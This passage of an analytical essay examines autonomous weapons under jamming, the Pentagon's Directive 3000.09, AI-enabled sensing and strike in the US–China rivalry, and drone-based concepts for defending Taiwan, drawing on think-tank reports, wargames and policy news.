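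For fixed targets in the Western Pacific, it is enough for a person to choose in advance. For moving targets, protected radios and relays could keep a person involved where the relays survive. Cable helps only over the last few kilometers. The case for letting the machine choose therefore depends on mobile targets that are worth attacking at once and that even a weak link can't reach.

### Mistakes that nobody can stop

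Mistakes are also hardest to correct in these conditions. Scharre warned the Senate in 2015 that autonomous systems are "brittle", meaning they can fail suddenly and badly when used outside the conditions they were designed for. One of his examples was automated stock trading, which played a part in a May 2010 crash that took nearly 10% off the American stock market within minutes.

Jules Hurst gives a simpler example in *Tools Are Not Strategies*, which the Modern War Institute included in a 2025 collection. Researchers had found that a Google image-recognition program easily identified vehicles on a road but made startling errors when the vehicles were overturned. Image recognition has improved since that 2019 paper, but it is still hard to gather training pictures of every kind of damage, camouflage and weather that a war will produce, and the enemy will try to create more variations.

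Deception is therefore a greater danger than chance error. An enemy who learns what a drone takes for a missile launcher can build decoys that fit the description, or make real launchers look like something else. Scharre thought that autonomous systems might be especially vulnerable to such manipulation. A human with a working link can also be deceived. Watling and Sylvia explain how an attacker could make an enemy camera repeat the same few seconds of video, so that its command post sees nothing change.

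The third risk is that many weapons will make the same mistake. Scharre examined this risk in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a CNAS report. In a passage Gizmodo quoted, he imagined an autonomous weapon attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and others of the same type doing the same.

Average error rates hide this danger. If 200 drones each have a 5% chance of attacking something they shouldn't, and their errors are independent, about ten will go wrong, and more than 20 would be very unusual. If instead the 5% is the chance that all of them meet a decoy that fools their shared software, 19 missions out of 20 will go perfectly and the other will produce 200 wrongful attacks. The average is ten per mission in both cases. With the shared flaw, a dozen missions in a row would go perfectly about 54% of the time, so a commander could easily come to trust the drones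 before the first disaster.

Scharre proposed "human circuit breakers", people placed where they can interrupt a misbehaving system, even if this causes some delay. They need some way to reach the machine, so this safeguard may be lost when communications are denied.

The American Patriot air defense system shows how hard it is to avoid fatal errors even when people are sitting beside the machine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 (CNAS 2017), killing all three aircrew. Scharre explains both errors in *Army of None*. The Patriot's computer misidentified the Tornado as a missile aimed at its radar, and the crew, with seconds to decide, fired. In the F-18 case, a false ballistic missile track appeared, and a commander ordered the launchers made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired by itself.

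*Machine Failing* (2024), a study in the Texas National Security Review, attributes the software failure to a long-standing disconnect between the contractors who wrote the program and the soldiers who used it, and argues that a different Army culture or structure would not have prevented it. That makes the case more troubling for autonomous drones, because people in the field may inherit a flaw they cannot see.

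Human supervision did not save either aircraft, but it let the Army change how the batteries operated afterward, which nobody can do for drones that are out of contact. Commanders can instead set limits in advance. The *Foreign Affairs* essay suggests boundaries, time limits, and a rule that the machine must get human approval before attacking anything within 500 meters of a hospital or school. Such limits reduce the damage from a mistake but don't detect it. A drone that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher inside the permitted area can attack it without breaking any of these limits.

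### If the alternative is not to fire

Supporters of autonomy raise a serious objection that jamming may leave a force that keeps a human in every decision with no usable weapon, and that its own soldiers and allies would then suffer. The *Foreign Affairs* essay predicts that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose". In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report for the Atlantic Council, Daniels (2026) urges the US military to assume that connections will be poor or absent in most future operations. Several defense and AI companies supported the report, but its warning about connections is not unusual. Daniels also finds that the technology is advancing faster than the testing, training and lines of authority needed to use it.

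Humans also make mistakes when deciding whether to fire. CNA (2018), a research organization that advises the US military, points out that friendly fire caused 17% of American casualties in major combat in Iraq in 2003. It concludes that keeping a person at the trigger will not eliminate the risk to civilians. If a machine made fewer mistakes than soldiers under fire, requiring soldiers to make the decision would be hard to justify as a way to protect people.

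The reply is sound for the narrow set of targets that remain from the discussion above, but much weaker elsewhere. An army whose FPV drones lose their links can still use cable-controlled drones, terminal guidance and missiles aimed at fixed targets. The prediction about waiting for approval also goes beyond the evidence from Ukraine, where both sides still rely mostly on human pilots and neither has won by doing without them. CNA's own remedy is to make more decisions early. From 2009, international forces in Afghanistan reduced the risk to civilians partly by considering it while planning operations, so that less depended on decisions made under pressure during them.

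Corbett offers another compromise. A drone that has lost its link searches the areas its commander chose, records any target it recognizes, and flies back toward the place where communications last worked. It then reports the coordinates, and people decide whether to fire. A 20-kilometer flight back at 100 kilometers per hour takes 12 minutes, by which time a moving launcher could be 8 kilometers away, though a stationary gun would still be there. This approach would miss some targets, but fewer than if the drone simply went home.

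### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which Scharre's working group drafted and the department issued in November 2012. Its stated purpose was to reduce the chance and the consequences of failures that lead to unintended attacks. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that the listed causes of such failures included "communications degradation".

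The 2012 text also required designers to ensure that, if communications failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uninhabited platform would not select and attack targets that an authorized operator had not already chosen. A drone could therefore finish an approved attack after losing contact but not start a new one.

The rule applied only to weapons classed as semi-autonomous. Under both the earlier and the 2023 text, a weapon that senior officials have reviewed and approved as autonomous may choose targets with or without a link. Both also call for a weapon to complete its attack within the time its commander intended, and the 2023 text adds that it must stay within the intended area. A weapon that cannot meet these limits has to break off or get instructions from an operator, so if the link is dead, it has to break off.

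The 2023 revision grew from 15 pages to 24. It added ethical principles for AI, a flowchart of the approval process and a working group to manage it, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense used the same words as before to summarize the central requirement, that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The people who approve a weapon decide what level is appropriate when nobody can communicate with it.

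On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until September 3, to revise the directive again and ordered a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, joined the argument over how to define autonomous weapons. Bondar and Mande want the definition to cover software that picks targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drone or missile itself. This would close a gap, because a drone that attacks only what it is told to attack looks semi-autonomous even if the instruction came from another machine.

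The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 includes a section on notifying Congress of waivers under the directive. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write the "appropriate levels" standard into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Compliance may matter more than the wording of the rules, since a congressional watchdog reported in October that military AI projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines (NPR, 2026).

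On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

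## AI-enabled sensing and strike in the US–China competition

Militaries want AI to do more than choose targets. The United States and China also hope it will speed up the whole battle network, from the first vague radar contact to the choice of missile. Both want this speed because ships and mobile launchers keep moving while people decide how to respond.

### What software can do for a battle network

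One use of AI is to combine data from many sensors. Stephen Biddle and Ivan Oelrich (2016), in *Future Warfare in the Western Pacific*, describe an over-the-horizon radar that, at the distance from China to Japan's east coast, would locate a ship to within 750 meters in range but only 9.4 kilometers from side to side, an area of about 7 square kilometers. A second such radar looking from a right angle would be precise in the direction the first measures poorly, and together they could narrow the area to a little over half a square kilometer. The hard part is working out which detections are of the same ship. If each radar detects the same ten ships, there are more than 3.6 million ways to pair the detections, and a wrong pairing shows a ship where there is none.

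Software can also recognize targets. Suppose satellite pictures show 1,000 ships, five of them American warships. A program that spots 95% of warships and mistakes 2% of other ships for warships would flag about 25 ships, only about five of them correctly. Firing at all 25 would be reckless, but checking them is far less work than checking all 1,000.

The next step is to match weapons to targets. There are nearly ten million ways to divide ten different missiles among five ships, and the best one depends on range, flight time, the ships' defenses and how many missiles the commander wants to keep. A computer can find a good answer in seconds if someone has first specified how important each ship is.

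Finally, software can coordinate a swarm. Ten drones that each pick one of ten ships at random will attack six or seven different ships on average, because some will pick the same ship. If the drones can exchange even a little data, they can attack all ten.

None of these jobs requires a machine to decide whether to attack, but they do require communication, because reports have to arrive before anyone can combine them. AI can reduce the amount of data sent, because a drone that recognizes a ship by itself can send a label and a position instead of an image. But a military that relies on combined reports also has more to lose from jamming.

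### Chinese and American ideas about the same war

Chinese military theorists describe modern war as "systems confrontation", a contest between whole networks of sensors, command posts, weapons and supply. In their view, a side wins by paralyzing the enemy's network. It does this by attacking the parts that hold the network together, which may take much less force than destroying ships and aircraft one by one. They call the next stage, in which AI is used throughout the network, "intelligentized" warfare. China's 2019 defense white paper described this stage as on the horizon.

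Robert Work, who had returned to CNAS after leaving the Pentagon, took up much of this in *A Joint Warfighting Concept for Systems Warfare* (CNAS, 2020). He also expected networks to fight networks, and noted that China had created a Strategic Support Force to attack enemy information systems. (China broke up that force in 2024 and divided its work among new ones.) Work proposed "human-machine collaborative battle networks" by about 2040. Some of the autonomy would be in software that helps people plan and decide, and some in vehicles and weapons that move and fight. The network would have several routes for its data, and its parts could keep operating under a commander's general intent when they lost contact with headquarters.

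Jamming is one reason for autonomy in the US–China competition, but the main reason is speed. Robert Work wanted American forces to observe, decide and act faster than their opponents. His evidence for this was thin. He relied on Garry Kasparov's observation that ordinary chess players with computers and a good method could beat stronger players who also had computers but used a worse method. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. People may stay useful for longer in war, which is much less orderly than chess, but the chess analogy is no longer evidence that they will.

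Much of the AI-enabled sensing and strike in this competition is still planned. Target recognition is furthest along on the American side. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and in February 2024 a US Central Command official told Bloomberg that it had helped identify targets for air strikes in the Middle East. Swarms are less advanced. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), a study of Chinese writings from 2019 to 2024, found that the PLA was exploring uncrewed systems and testing swarm technology for a possible invasion of Taiwan. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research center, judged neither Chinese swarms nor Chinese teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft to be "fully realized", though swarms were closer to use.

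China's advantage in numbers is more certain. It already has a large and varied drone fleet, and in 2024 it ordered a million one-way attack drones for delivery by 2026, according to a report summarized by The Washington Times (2025). The order does not prove that the drones will be delivered or that they can coordinate as a swarm. But even simple drones in such numbers would use up many interceptors.

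### How far from the coast denial works

Biddle and Oelrich concluded that by 2040 a country would find it very hard to deny movement to enemy ships and aircraft beyond about 400 to 600 kilometers from a friendly coast. They assumed that both sides had mature technology and that neither could outspend the other.

Their argument begins with the curve of the Earth. Only radar can search wide areas of sea by day and night and in any weather, and a radar precise enough to guide a weapon needs a clear line to its target. If h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the target in meters, the greatest distance in kilometers at which the radar can see the target is roughly

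d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

The formula comes from geometry. A straight line from height h touches the Earth's surface at a distance of about √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight*, a page from a radar handbook, explains that air bends radio waves slightly downward, so engineers use a radius a third larger than the real one. With that radius, the constant is 4.12.

A radar 20 meters above the sea can see a ship 20 meters high at up to about 37 kilometers. A radar on an aircraft at 9,000 meters can see the same ship at up to about 409 kilometers. Doubling the aircraft's altitude to 18,000 meters extends the range only to about 571 kilometers, because the distance grows with the square root of the height.

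The radar aircraft would also be vulnerable to attack. Its signal weakens on the way to the target and back, so the target can detect the radar from much farther away than the radar can detect the target. Fighters could guard the aircraft, but the enemy chooses when to attack and can bring more fighters than are on patrol. Biddle and Oelrich thought that the only affordable protection was anti-aircraft missiles on trucks hidden on land. Those trucks cannot follow the aircraft out to sea, so it would have to stay within a few tens of kilometers of the coast.

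Satellites see much farther, but they fly on predictable paths. Putting a kilogram into low orbit takes about five times as much energy as lifting it to the same height, and at orbital speed even a small object in its path will destroy a satellite. Biddle and Oelrich estimated that an anti-satellite weapon would cost 100 to 1,000 times less than the satellites of the day. A country that kept replacing its lost satellites would run out of money before its opponent did.

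If they are right, China could make the waters around Taiwan too dangerous for ships, but Japan, South Korea and the Philippines would be mostly or entirely beyond its reach. Neither side's ships or aircraft could move freely across much of the East and South China Seas. This limit doesn't protect the runways discussed in *First Strike*, because China doesn't need radar aircraft to find a runway.

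### Whether satellites and AI have changed the answer

China has many more satellites than it did in 2016. By 2025 the US Space Force counted more than 500 that could gather intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance data. In 2023 China launched a radar satellite into geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometers up, far beyond the reach of missiles designed to hit satellites in low orbit. Biddle and Oelrich conceded that the attacker's cost advantage shrinks as satellites get smaller, but did not expect it to disappear.

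Their argument is also about a long war, in which each side has time to destroy the other's satellites, but China may not need one. If its satellites can track American ships for even the first few days, China could use its long-range missiles when they would do most to delay an American response.

AI can pick out ships in satellite images before their positions are too old to use, and it can help many cheap drones do the work of one expensive radar aircraft, though it can't extend a sensor's view over the horizon. The drones are the more serious challenge to Biddle and Oelrich's argument, which assumes that a radar aircraft is too scarce to risk. Biddle and Oelrich considered drones with cameras and infrared sensors, but objected that bad weather would force the drones to fly close to warships that could shoot them down. Losing drones matters less if they are cheap, but they still need a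 way to transmit what they detect.

The 400-to-600-kilometer limit is a poor guide to the first days of a war but becomes more useful if the war lasts months. No two countries have fought a war in which each destroyed the other's satellites, so nobody knows how quickly that change would happen.

### Denying the strait to China

An invading Chinese fleet would face the same problem that A2/AD poses for the United States, because it would have to cross open water within range of an enemy on land. Biddle and Oelrich (2016) wrote in *Can the United States Command the Commons in East Asia?*, a policy brief based on their article, that Taiwan could use the same technologies to inflict prohibitive losses on an amphibious invasion, though China could still cut off its trade.

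Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, gave this idea its best-known name in June 2024. He told the Washington Post that he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" that would make Chinese forces miserable for a month and give him time for everything else (quoted in Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger*, 2026).

The same month, CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) examined whether drones could help defeat an invasion. CNAS compiled a dataset of countries' efforts to acquire military drones, and of drone transfers, from January 1995 to September 2023. It studied how drones performed in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, then ran a tabletop exercise to work out how the United States, Taiwan and China might use them.

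The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) found that if China had invaded Taiwan at the time of the study, it would have been better placed to use drones than Taiwan or the United States. China had a large drone fleet nearby, while American drones would have had to come from far away and therefore needed range and endurance, which are expensive. CNAS wanted the United States to buy "good enough" long-range drones in large numbers and consider storing shorter-range ones on Taiwan before a war. It also recommended one-way attack drones with fairly simple autonomy to overwhelm the Chinese navy's defenses. But it expected most American drones to remain remotely piloted or semi-autonomous, and asked the Pentagon to train more pilots.

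The method was better suited to finding uses for drones than to measuring how well they would work. Most of the combat evidence came from land wars fought over short distances, and the players in the exercise were supposed to invent new tactics, not test old ones. In wargames run by the US Air Force and RAND, highly autonomous networked drones were decisive in defending Taiwan, according to TWZ's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames*, but those games also depended on assumptions about drones not yet in service.

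In *Hellscape for Taiwan*, another CNAS report, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) turned Paparo's phrase into a detailed plan, but assigned it to Taiwan, which can use shorter-range and cheaper drones. Attacks would become denser as the fleet approached. From about 80 to 40 kilometers off the coast, Taiwan would attack with long-range drones, drone boats, underwater drones and anti-ship missiles. Sea mines would slow the landing craft farther in, and small drones would attack them over the last 5 kilometers and on the beaches.

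Jamming is central to this plan. Pettyjohn and Campbell assumed that Taiwan could not count on tracking individual ships or communicating over long distances, so the weapons in the outer zone would need to navigate and home in on targets by themselves. Drone boats would be autonomous weapons, because they would search areas chosen by people and attack the ships they found. Taiwan would deliberately give up choosing the most valuable targets, because finding a fleet is much easier than tracking one ship within it.

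By one estimate, a raid by 100 attack drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles, without GPS or in-flight updates, could damage about ten ships. The drones alone would hit only two or three. China has more than 140 major surface warships, and damaging that many at the same rate would take 14 raids, with 1,400 drones and 700 Harpoons, not counting those needed for landing ships and requisitioned civilian vessels. The estimate gives little support to the idea that cheap drones could stop an invasion without expensive missiles, even though Taiwan would not have to hit every ship.

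*The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a 2025 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, made the strongest claim about autonomy. It called fully autonomous weapons "necessary" for an American defense of the island because communications there would be impossible. It also expected these weapons to be at least five years away, so the United States would have to fight without them if China attacked in 2027, the report's reference year for an attack.

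The report also said that a blockade was China's most likely strategy and that American leaders would be unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons against one because of the risk of escalation. A drone boat that attacks whatever it finds would be useless in a blockade, where Chinese coast guard ships, warships and neutral merchant vessels would share the same water, possibly without any shooting. The Belfer Center's case therefore applies most strongly to a full invasion under heavy jamming, and even then missiles and semi-autonomous weapons could do part of the work.

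Better defenses do not always strengthen the case for autonomy either. The Belfer Center argued that jamming, anti-aircraft guns and lasers would reduce the value of semi-autonomous drones and make full autonomy more urgent. The argument holds for jamming, but guns and lasers can shoot down an autonomous drone as easily as any other.

### Replicator and the new command

In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator program, which was supposed to field thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems (ones cheap enough to lose) within two years. By late 2024 the Pentagon had awarded contracts to more than 30 companies and picked firms to write software that would let the systems work together, but it kept many details secret. Press reports in 2025 said the military had received hundreds of systems by the deadline, not thousands.

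Funding for military autonomy kept growing anyway. For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, including about $9.4 billion for aircraft. Most of the total would buy uncrewed systems of many kinds, so it is a poor measure of spending on weapons that choose their own targets.

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the services. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a four-star officer would lead it and that the Pentagon would ask Congress for the necessary legislation. A temporary team called Project Agincourt would prepare for the command, which has a target start date of October 1, 2027.

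Officials have mostly justified these programs on the grounds of numbers and speed. Hicks said it was time to "scale" with systems that would be harder to plan for, hit and beat. Hegseth argued that Ukraine had shown the value of adapting quickly, and promised to bring soldiers, engineers and companies closer together. Vincent's account of the speech doesn't mention jamming. Numbers and speed are good reasons to buy many drones and improve them often, but they would apply equally to drones with human pilots. The argument that a jammed weapon must choose its own targets comes mainly from analysts such as Pettyjohn and Campbell, and from the Belfer Center.

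### Deterring a war or hurrying into one

Supporters hope that AI-enabled sensing and strike will prevent a war. If Chinese leaders expect to lose too much of their fleet in the Taiwan Strait, they may decide not to send it. Uncrewed weapons may also make a crisis less dangerous, because no pilot dies when a drone is shot down and the government that lost it has less reason to retaliate. But *Swarms over the Strait*, a CNAS report, notes that lower costs can also make war more tempting.

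The Belfer Center feared that an American buildup would lead China to build more autonomous weapons of its own, in a race that China's larger drone industry might win. There is already some sign of this. CNA found that Chinese interest in swarms came partly from worry about American progress with drones, and American planners in turn cite Chinese numbers.

A further danger is that each side may gain by attacking first. Suppose each side has 100 missile launchers, and each launcher can destroy 0.6 enemy launchers in one salvo. The side that fires first destroys 60. The remaining 40 fire back and destroy 24, so the attacker ends up with 76 launchers and the defender with 40. If both sides hide and disperse their launchers so well that each launcher can destroy only 0.2 enemy launchers, the same exchange leaves the attacker with 84 and the defender with 80, which reduces the advantage of firing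 first from 36 launchers to four.

In this example, the incentive to strike first depends on how easily each side can destroy the other's weapons, and autonomy could make that easier or harder. Thousands of small drones hidden around Taiwan would be hard to destroy in advance, but AI that found hidden launchers quickly would restore the advantage of shooting first. China could also see weapons meant to defend Taiwan as a threat. Pettyjohn and Campbell wanted attack drones with a range of at least 300 kilometers so that Taiwan could launch them from many places, but drones with that range could also reach the Chinese coast from western Taiwan.

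Work made attacking "effectively first" a basic principle of war with guided munitions. But he also assumed that no American president would start a war with a nuclear power, so his concept required American forces to survive the enemy's first salvo.

Dougherty (2021), in *More than Half the Battle*, drew on more than ten CNAS wargames set around 2030. In nearly every game where American forces used current methods, the Chinese or Russian team gained an enormous advantage by disrupting the American team's information and command. Dougherty concluded that the Pentagon should stop trying to recover the information dominance it had enjoyed since the Gulf War, and should instead learn to fight "effectively enough" with damaged networks while doing comparable damage to the enemy's. Dougherty called this "degradation dominance" and compared it to how American forces became good at fighting at night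 after Vietnam.

The advice would require commanders to delegate more decisions, accept less precise targeting of minor targets, and practice with unreliable communications. If it worked, China would gain less from attacking American networks or from a surprise attack. The evidence comes from war games, whose players may have been bolder than real leaders with nuclear weapons. Still, the advice doesn't rely on predicting exactly how well Chinese jamming will work, which is a considerable advantage over plans that depend on the network staying up.

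Dougherty's approach would also hand some decisions to machines, through what the report calls "bounded autonomy". This helps keep a force fighting after it loses contact, but it creates a problem if the two governments agree to a ceasefire. A battalion that has lost its radio may still hear of the ceasefire from a messenger or a neighboring unit, but a drone boat searching the strait with a dead link would keep attacking ships until it ran out of fuel or reached a time limit set before launch.
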